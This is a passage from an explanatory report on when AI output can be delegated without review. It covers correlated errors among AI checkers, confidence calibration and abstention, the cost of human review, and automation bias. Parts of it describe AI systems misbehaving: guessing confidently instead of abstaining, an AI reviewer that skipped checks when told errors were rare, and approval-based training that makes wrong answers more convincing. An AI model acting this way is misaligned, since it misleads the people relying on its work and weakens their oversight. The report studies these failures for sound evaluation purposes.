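p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, 1% of errors get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 3.7% do when the correlation between their misses is 0.3. The second checker is still worth having, but nearly four times as many errors get through as a firm would expect if it assumed the checkers were independent.

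Adding more AI checkers soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For this panel of nine, that gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer on those.

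In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a similar limit with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so checking how often pairs fail together can underestimate how often all the models do. A faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong, so the true rate of shared failure could be lower than 5.2%.

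Using models from different developers is a sensible but weak precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that mixing developers made errors less correlated but barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. Chen found that without a reliable way to tell which model to trust on each question, combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers. The accounting firm could still have a second AI read every letter, but it should plant some serious errors first and count how many both systems miss.

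Shared errors are also a problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 accounting firms, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the firms use one AI and a single flaw triggers every claim, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

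Chen compares shared AI failures to a known problem in credit markets, where standard models underestimate how often many borrowers default together. An insurer could make the same mistake if it based firms' premiums on past errors by their human staff. It would need to know which AI model each firm uses, and either hold enough money to pay if they all claim in the same year or limit how many firms using the same model it covers.

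## Calibration and abstention: can the system tell which outputs will fail?

Errors are a much smaller problem for a firm, or its insurer, if the AI flags them before anyone acts on them. Suppose the accounting firm's old AI makes a costly error in 20 of every 100 letters. It flags all 20 for the partner, along with 10 sound letters. The partner reads those 30, fixes the errors and sends the other 70 unread, so no costly error goes out. A newer AI makes a costly error in only one letter in 100 but never flags it. If the partner reads 30 of its letters at random, there is a 70% chance that the error goes out. The newer AI makes far fewer errors and would probably win more comparisons, but the old one is safer to use.

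An AI can flag a doubtful case by abstaining, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. It can also attach a confidence score to each output and let the firm decide which scores are too low.

### Measuring confidence

Suppose systems E and F each write the same ten letters. Both get letters 1 to 8 right and letters 9 and 10 wrong, but they state different chances of being right.

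| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, letters 1–8 (right) | 80% | 90% |
| Stated confidence, letters 9–10 (wrong) | 80% | 30% |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 14 points |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.026 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of letters that were right, with letters grouped by stated confidence and each group weighted by its size. E has one group, with 80% confidence and 80% right, so its error is zero. F has a gap of 10 points on eight letters and 30 points on two, so its error is 14 points.

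The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right letter and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. E scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16, and F scores (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.026.

E is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a partner decide which letters to read. Although F is badly calibrated, the partner could read the two letters marked 30% and send the rest. F has the better Brier score because that measure depends on sorting as well as calibration. It also depends on accuracy, so a system that is right 97% of the time and always states 97% would score 0.029, almost the same as F, without sorting anything.

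Researchers measure sorting separately with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. E's AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin flip, and F's is a perfect 1.

Real systems can resemble E. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex attempt 100 software repairs, then had a second copy of the model estimate the chance that each repair worked. The average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the repairs worked. A standard statistical rescaling cut the calibration error to about one point. It couldn't improve the AUROC, which was only 0.58, because rescaling changes the scores without changing their order. Correcting a general bias in an AI's confidence is much easier than making the AI better at recognizing its failures.

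### Sending only the surest letters

If the confidence scores separate good letters from bad, the firm can send the highest-scoring letters unread and review the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of letters accepted without review, and selective risk is the error rate within that share. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other, and *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits the curve to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

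Here is an invented curve for 10,000 letters, 300 of which contain a costly error:

| Most confident letters sent unread | Costly errors among them | Selective risk | Error rate among the letters just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 of 2,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 8 of 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| 80% | 29 of 8,000 | 0.36% | 0.70% |
| 100% | 300 of 10,000 | 3.00% | 13.55% |

Choosing the letters with system E's highest confidence scores is no better than choosing at random, so its selective risk would be about the same at every coverage. In the table, by contrast, reviewing only the fifth of the letters with the lowest confidence scores catches 271 of the 300 errors.

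A firm can choose the highest risk it will accept and send as many letters as possible within that limit, or choose how many letters it can review and take whatever risk results. Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) dates to a 1957 paper, instead derives the cutoff from the costs of errors and reviews.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a letter contains a severe error, L the cost of that error, and c the cost of having a person review the letter. Assume that the reviewer catches and fixes every severe error. Sending the letter unread then costs p × L on average, and reviewing it costs c. The firm should review the letter when

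p × L > c, or p > c / L

In the earlier example of systems A and B, a severe error cost 500 units. If a review costs 2 units, the partner should read any letter whose chance of containing a severe error exceeds 2/500, or 0.4%. If the partner catches only half of such errors, a review is worth half as much, so the threshold doubles to 0.8%.

The rule applies to each letter, so a good average isn't enough. In the table, the top 80% of letters have a selective risk of 0.36%, which is under the threshold. But the last 3,000 of them contain 21 errors, which would cost 10,500 units, while reviewing all 3,000 would cost 6,000. The firm should send the top half unread and review the rest.

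*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that following the rule doesn't require knowing the exact probability, only which side of the threshold a case falls on. The AI has to distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 1% risk, but it doesn't have to distinguish 10% from 40%, because the partner reads both of those letters.

A calibration error of a few points is no evidence that an AI can tell which of its outputs will fail. Suppose an AI states a 0.1% risk for every letter and the true risk is 3.1%, a calibration error of only 3 points. A partner who trusted the scores would send every letter unread, at an average cost of 15.5 units per letter, when reviewing each one would have cost 2. This overconfidence would add only 0.03², or 0.0009, to the Brier score.

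Even a much smaller calibration error can hide a few letters whose risk is badly understated. If one letter in a hundred has a stated risk of 0.1% and a true risk of 10%, those letters add only a tenth of a percentage point to the average calibration error, but each has an expected loss of 50 units. A firm therefore needs to know the severe-error rate among the letters it would send unread, not just the calibration error across all its letters.

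### Tests that reward guessing

Language models often guess when they should abstain, perhaps partly because of how developers test them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three tries, all wrong.

They trace such errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage, even if the text contains no errors.

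Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know," but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

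They propose stating a confidence target t in the test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the expected score for answering with confidence p is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 90%.

This applies Chow's rule to exam scoring. The accounting firm's threshold of 0.4% corresponds to a confidence target of 99.6% and a penalty of 249 points for each wrong answer. The highest example target Kalai and colleagues suggest is 90%, so a model could do very well on a test scored that way and still guess far too often for the firm.

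The proof shows how a model that maximizes its score should behave, but not how much of real models' guessing comes from the way tests are scored. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats all errors as equally bad. They consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on who uses the answer and for what. This is much less of a problem for a firm testing an AI on its own letters.

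Some newer tests do penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page also describes a version of Harvey's legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. *KARL* (2026) changes training, using reinforcement learning to teach models to abstain on questions beyond their knowledge, with a reliability score that penalizes both reckless guessing and needless refusal. These additions are welcome, but Kalai and colleagues wanted the scoring of popular benchmarks to change, since a few extra tests can't outweigh many that reward guessing.

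### What current models do when they don't know

AA-Omniscience covers six areas, including health and law. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, at 67, and the highest accuracy, at 79%. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 9%. When it didn't give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

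Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon are much more likely to abstain. Of the questions they didn't get right, they answered only 4% wrongly. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, so a low rate indicates caution rather than knowledge. No model got more than 79% of questions right, so even the two Gemini models must have been wrong on at least 0.7% of all questions.

These error rates are above 0.4%, but the questions are deliberately hard and the models can't look anything up. An AI that drafts routine letters with access to the tax code could do much better. The scoring is also too lenient for a tax firm, because a wrong answer loses one point. Under the formula of Kalai and colleagues, that penalty rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% confident.

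A hospital or a law firm would want results for its own field. Artificial Analysis publishes these too, but it normalizes them against the other models tested, so a top score in health means only that the other models did worse.

Which model scores higher can depend on how a test treats abstention. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A test that counts only right answers would rank Mythos 5.1 higher, but it scores slightly lower than Mythos 5 when wrong answers are penalized. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 similarly ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have abstained.

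In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A partner who relies on the letter's tone may therefore be misled, but the finding suggests that developers might be able to extract a better warning than the model's own words.

Models sometimes fail on easy questions too, so the firm could miss errors if it ignored confidence scores and left easy letters unread. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly on every attempt. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a score of 92.4% for the leading model. The model gave at least one wrong answer on the other 7.6% of questions, so its chance of error on any one attempt could be much lower than 7.6%.

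### Long tasks

Agents that work through many steps can be far more overconfident than the physicians and lawyers described earlier. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave its repairs an average 77% chance of success, but only 22% succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 gave its repairs 61%, and 27% succeeded. These models are about a year old, and newer ones succeed more often. Reviewing only the repairs that received low estimates would have missed many failures, because across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher.

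All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before they started, when they had seen only the problem and the existing code, than after seeing the finished repair, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible repair distracts the model from how hard the problem is. In one case, a model gave itself a 45% chance of success beforehand because it would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a neat-looking repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

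Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on research questions. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, meaning that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 85% of the time. This may be because a model can check a research answer against each clue in the question, while a faulty repair can look just like a sound one.

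But the confidence measures gave little warning of failure until late in a task. Halfway through, none had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even at 90% of the way all were below 0.70. The main reason seems to be that agents often change direction. On one set of questions, they did so at least once in 87% of attempts. In one attempt to find a headmaster who later became an ambassador, the agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% after the agent combined the clues differently and found the right person.

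A firm therefore shouldn't stop an agent just because it sounds doubtful halfway through, or let it continue just because it sounds sure. Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the end and starting over if the final confidence is low. This is sensible with an AUROC of 0.85, since an unnecessary restart only uses some extra computing time. Sending out work without reading it is riskier, because at that AUROC many wrong answers still get higher confidence scores than right ones.

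Other researchers are trying to improve these forecasts. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates the chance of success from everything the agent did, not just its final output. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier calibration training covered single answers, not whether a long task would succeed.

### Confidence in what?

The firm has to know what a confidence score measures before using it. An AI could be 99% sure that every sentence in Anna's condo letter is true and 80% sure that a grader would prefer it to an accountant's letter. But if the letter leaves out the 2027 deadline, neither figure is the chance that Anna will lose her tax exclusion by following the letter.

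Chow's rule requires the probability of harm, but most of the measurements above concern whether an answer is correct, which is only a rough substitute. A letter with a misspelled street name is incorrect but harmless, so a partner who reviewed every letter with more than a 0.4% chance of any mistake would probably have to read them all.

Preference is a worse substitute because raters tend to reward a confident tone and penalize a refusal to answer, as the experiments with crowd workers showed. An AI trained to predict its win rate could therefore be well calibrated about winning yet still give its highest scores to smoothly written letters that lack a necessary warning.

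The firm could ask the system for the probability that a letter would fail its critical-error gate, which is a narrower question than whether the letter is good. The firm would then have to compare the answers with the faults that accountants found, because asking about harm doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of it.

### What confidence scores miss

A model's stated confidence can depend heavily on how someone asks for it. Kaddour and colleagues had two copies of a model estimate the chance that a repair to a library catalog was correct. The repair failed, but one copy put the chance at 85%. The other, prompted to look for bugs first, found that the program would still leave out the new field and put the chance at 25%.

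Looking for bugs helped in that case, but it didn't always make the scores better at separating repairs that worked from those that didn't. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by about 11 points on repairs that worked and 12 on those that didn't, so the scores separated them no better than before. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the failures, though the difference could be due to chance. A shift of 11 points is more than 25 times the firm's threshold of 0.4%. If the firm rewords its prompt or switches models, it has to test the scores again.

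Unfamiliar cases are harder to prepare for, because the firm can check the AI's confidence only against cases whose outcomes it knows. If Congress changes the rules on selling a home, even excellent scores on last year's letters can't show whether the AI will detect that its information is out of date. A statistical method called conformal prediction can guarantee how often a set of possible answers includes the right one. As *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* explains, the guarantee assumes that all cases come independently from the same source, and a change in the law breaks that assumption.

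Asking several models doesn't solve this, because they can all be confidently wrong. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict whether each of the software repairs would succeed before attempting it. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but were right in only 13% of those.

Omissions are the hardest errors to flag, because an AI can't express doubt about something it never considered. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested agents on 70 requests about spreadsheets. One request was for the codes that mark housebound patients in a file of clinical data. GPT-6 Astra gave three codes, all correct, but the file contained eight. It could have justifiably reported high confidence in each of the three, and a hospital using the list would still have missed patients.

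An AI's statement that information is missing can also be wrong. In another task, Astra recommended two products that were awaiting certification and stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling the certification. Another tab listed who was responsible and showed that only one of the products was cleared. A reader could easily have taken Astra's statement as a sign of care.

Garre and colleagues suggest making the agent list every tab and embedded object before it answers. The accounting firm could similarly make the AI list every deadline it checked, so the partner can compare the list with the client's file. The firm should also spot-check letters with high confidence scores, since nobody would otherwise read them. The accountant doing the check should work out the advice from the client's file before reading the AI's letter, in order to notice any deadline the letter omits.

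## What delegation costs, with and without review

Working out the advice before reading the AI's letter can take an accountant almost as long as writing the letter. To decide how much checking is worth paying for, the firm has to add up what a finished letter costs, including the harm from mistakes that nobody catches:

expected cost = labor + review + rework + Σ (frequency × cost × share missed)

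Labor is the cost of producing the first version, and rework is the cost of redoing whatever the reviewer rejects. Σ sums the last term over every severity tier. For each tier, that term is how often such an error occurs, times the harm it does, times the share that reviewers miss, which is one minus the detection rate. Without review, the share missed is 100%.

A win rate gives none of these figures. It comes closest to predicting rework, since a reviewer might reject the AI's draft about as often as graders preferred the expert's. But in the earlier example, system B lost 20 of every 100 comparisons, and only two of those 20 outputs contained a severe error.

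Suppose the expert's labor costs 5 units per task and a review costs 2. The reviewer catches 90% of severe errors and no minor ones, and the expert redoes the work whenever the reviewer catches a severe error. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the AI's running cost and any errors in the redone work.

| | Labor | Review | Rework | Minor errors | Severe errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
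| Expert | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 6.30 |
| System B, no review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 10.00 | 10.18 |
| System B, full review | 0 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 3.27 |

Without review, B costs more than the expert even though its labor is free. With review, B costs about half as much as the expert, and two severe errors reach clients per thousand tasks, the same as when the expert does the work.

That result depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer catches a share d of severe errors, B costs 12.18 − 9.9d with review, which is less than the expert only when d is above about 59%. Between 20% and 59%, review makes B less costly, but the expert still costs less. A reviewer can also introduce errors, as Emanuel and Baker-Butler warn. If the reviewer added a severe error to more than about six drafts in a thousand, B would again cost more than the expert.

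System A has the same 80% win rate as System B but makes no severe errors. Delegating to A costs 0.2 without review and 2.2 with it, so the firm should review only B's work.

### How cheap a severe error has to be

B can also be worth using without review if its severe errors cost little enough. Only the cost of a severe error varies in the table.

| Cost of a severe error | Expert | B, no review | B, full review |
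|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.40 | 1.18 | 2.37 |
| 200 | 5.70 | 4.18 | 2.67 |
| 500 | 6.30 | 10.18 | 3.27 |
| 5,000 | 15.30 | 100.18 | 12.27 |

Below about 116 units, using B without review is the cheapest choice. From there to about 284, it still costs less than the expert but more than using B with review. Above 284, it costs the most of the three. A weaker reviewer widens the range in which skipping review is cheapest. If the reviewer catches only half of severe errors, the first threshold rises from 116 to 205.

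These totals combine the firm's savings with its clients' losses, which is a problem if the savings and losses go to different people. When a severe error does 100 units of harm, B's errors do 2.18 units of harm per task without review and the expert's do 0.50. The firm saves 5 units of labor, so the total favors B, but the clients are worse off unless the firm passes on enough of the savings.

Often nobody knows how long a severe error will take to deal with. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests calculating the break-even time by dividing the time saved per task by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

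Lijo applies this to an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was bad at problems of that kind. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. A client who had acted on a wrong answer would probably lose more than that.

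### GDPval's review-and-redo model

OpenAI did a simpler version of this calculation for GDPval. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do one of the published tasks and GPT-5 takes about four and a half, so GPT-5 looks 90 times as fast. But that comparison leaves out the time someone would spend checking the model's work.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore imagine an expert who gets a draft from GPT-5, reviews it and does the whole task over if the draft isn't good enough. For the review they use the time graders took to assess a task they hadn't seen before, 109 minutes on average. For the chance that the expert accepts the draft they use GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%. The average time is then

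4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

An expert who tries the AI once, then does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough, is on average only 1.12 times as fast as one working without AI. If the expert keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough, the average time falls to 113.5 / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast. In this model, an AI needs a win rate of about 28% before a single try saves any time. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so experts who tried it first would take longer on average than those who never used it.

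Using the win rate as the chance of acceptance probably understates how much time GPT-5 saves, because by the severity grades discussed earlier, as much as 82% of its work may have been usable. At that acceptance rate, the average time falls to 186 minutes and the gain rises to about 2.2-fold. A draft with a small flaw may also not need a complete redo. Lijo calculates that even if fixing a rejected draft took no time, the gain could not exceed 3.56-fold, because the expert still spends 109 minutes on every review. The firm could get closer to that limit with a better model, but could raise it only by making review faster.

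The model is also biased toward GPT-5 because it assumes that the expert never accepts a bad draft and, as the researchers acknowledge, leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. On the single-try figures, GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes per task. One extra catastrophic mistake per hundred tasks would cancel that saving if the mistake cost more than about 73 hours of work, as a lawsuit easily could. However, Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time supervisors spend reviewing the professional's own work and the chance that this work is bad.

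### How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers can catch about 90% of errors when the work is short and the errors are familiar. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers put common errors, such as omissions and left-right confusions, into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. The fastest reader spent about 25 seconds on each report.

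People do worse when they have to work out for themselves what could be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers build small features with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the error in only 28 of these 71 tasks (39%). Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

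Reviewing papers for journals is similarly hard. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in manuscripts, and that training helped little. The last column of the table applies each detection rate to the example, where the expert costs 6.30 and B costs 10.18 without review.

| Reviewers | Severe errors caught | Cost of system B with review |
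|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 89.3% | 3.34 |
| Attending physicians and residents | 80.0% | 4.26 |
| Programmers | 39% | 8.28 |
| Scientific reviewers | 25–33% | 8.9–9.7 |

None of these people were reading tax letters, so the costs are only illustrations. But a firm would lose money by replacing its staff with B if its partner caught errors at the same rate as the programmers.

The programmers also didn't realize how much they had missed. On 79% of the tasks where they left the error in, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the error and 3.49 when they didn't. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went to the repair. If thorough checking doubled the cost of a review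 to 4 units and caught 90% of errors, B would cost 5.27 units, still less than the expert.

### Following wrong advice

Reviewers can miss an error they would have avoided on their own, because seeing the AI's answer inclines them to accept it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore gave only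 partial protection, but the suggestions were simulated, so these figures don't carry over to a real product.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given advice without errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

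Flagging doubtful cases can help reviewers. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians again received advice that contained errors in half the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and the three models might miss more of the mistakes an AI makes by itself.

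Sending a doubtful case to a person may not correct the AI's error if that person sees the AI's answer first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's leading answers made people 17.4 percentage points more accurate on the questions the AI had got right. Their accuracy did not clearly improve on the questions the AI had got wrong, and they adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not.

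### Rare errors and polished work

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a good AI makes, so their detection rates may be too optimistic. People tend to overlook things that seldom appear. In a laboratory experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained it, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport screeners have the same problem and that researchers have found the problem hard to reduce.

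Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgments usually lowered the miss rate, but not in a test where only 10% of cases were positive and individuals missed more than half of those. When individuals miss most positive cases, a majority vote tends to miss them too.

A visible failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the AI's code had visibly failed on the task just before. When the AI's code was correct on one task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the mixes of tasks differed, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

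Checking less as the AI improves can also be sensible. Lijo models a reviewer for whom each extra minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error, and who stops when another minute is expected to save less than a minute. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten and missing it loses 600 minutes. If 8.5% of drafts contain an error, this reviewer checks for about 11.5 minutes and catches 90% of the errors. If the AI improves until only 4.25% of drafts contain one, the reviewer checks for about eight minutes and catches 80%. Either way, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. In this model, a better AI saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that reach clients until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking stops being worthwhile.

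An employer may find it hard to make reviewers more careful by paying them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the AI's accuracy approaches 100%. A reviewer who approves everything from an AI that is right 99% of the time will look 99% accurate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds, in another model, that rewarding the checking itself reduces harmful delegation. A firm could do this by paying reviewers for the errors they find, including errors the firm planted.

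AI reviewers can be careless for a similar reason. Lijo had one AI check financial briefs drafted by another. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it looked up figures in every brief and let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through because it didn't look up enough figures.

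As AI work becomes more polished, its remaining errors may be harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human approval leaves the errors people don't notice. This fits the earlier finding by Wen and colleagues that such training made wrong answers more convincing.

Developers can try to make the errors easier to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Such a display could still save time for reviewers who already detect errors well, but it would not help reviewers with low detection rates catch the errors they miss.

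### What checking takes in practice

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed adults, who said they used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including 6% entirely unchanged. Light editing could mean that the work was good or that nobody checked it closely, and the survey doesn't show which. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, though some workers may have been doing more of the task or doing it better.

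Other surveys found that corrections take more time. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) describes a study by the software company Workday, which found that employees spend nearly 40% of the time they save with AI on rework such as fact-checking and rewriting. Workday's *The Productivity Paradox* adds that the most frequent users spend the most of their saved time on checking. In another company's survey, reported by HR Dive, nearly half of respondents said that when AI output needs correcting, it takes about as long as doing the task by hand, and 11% said it takes longer.

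Both companies sell workplace services, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Programmers in a 2025 experiment by METR, an AI research group, took 19% longer with AI. Lijo notes that they misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

Records of actual use avoid that problem. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined computer logs from 75 health-care workers in New York whose system drafted replies to patients' messages. The workers used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so staff had extra text to read even when no reply was needed. The drafts date from 2023 and 2024, but Dartmouth's newer *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) also reports that AI replies can create work, because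 errors and unnecessary details leave physicians with more editing.

A system's accuracy doesn't show how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the finished work 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. If each review costs 2 units, the first system costs an average of about 0.19 units more per task to review.

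### When a win rate is enough

If errors are minor, visible and easy to reverse, the harm from missed errors is close to zero, and what matters most is how often people will want to use the AI's work. A win rate measures that fairly well. For example, a marketing team testing headlines on its own website can replace a dull one in a minute.

All three conditions matter. A wrong price on the same website is visible and easy to correct, but it may be expensive if a thousand customers order before anyone fixes it. A bookkeeping error of a few cents is cheap, but if nobody sees it, the system can repeat it in every invoice for a year.

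A win rate is also useful when a person chooses between an AI's draft and a professional's, because that choice repeats the test. If the marketing director judges headlines as the graders did, an AI that wins 60% of comparisons will supply about 60% of the headlines. But the team still pays a copywriter to write every competing headline, so it gets better headlines without saving labor. The team could instead have the director choose between drafts from two AI systems, and would then need their win rate against each other.

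The accounting partner has only the AI's letter to read, because the firm used the AI so that nobody on the staff would have to write one. A wrong filing year is expensive and may go unnoticed until the tax authority contacts the client. The partner needs to know how often the AI makes such mistakes and how often a partner reading the letter would notice them.

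## How much evidence a license needs, and what existing approvals ask for

The accounting firm needs to check far more than 100 letters before the partner stops reading them. The lower the rate of severe errors the firm wants to show, the more letters it needs to check.

### How many clean tasks are enough

Suppose an AI makes a severe error with probability p on each task, independently of the others. The chance that n tasks contain no severe error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

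(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the true error rate when a test finds no errors in n cases. If the true rate were higher, the test would find no errors less than 5% of the time.

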